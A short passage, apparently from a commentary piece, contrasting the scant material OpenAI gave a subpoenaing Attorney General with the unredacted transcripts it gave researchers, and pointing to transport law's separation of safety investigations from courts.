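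The Attorney General had already subpoenaed OpenAI, and complains of receiving little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues, who had no legal powers, more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. A company that expects a lawsuit has good reason to give a prosecutor less than it gives a researcher. Transport law is meant to solve this problem by keeping safety investigations separate from the courts.
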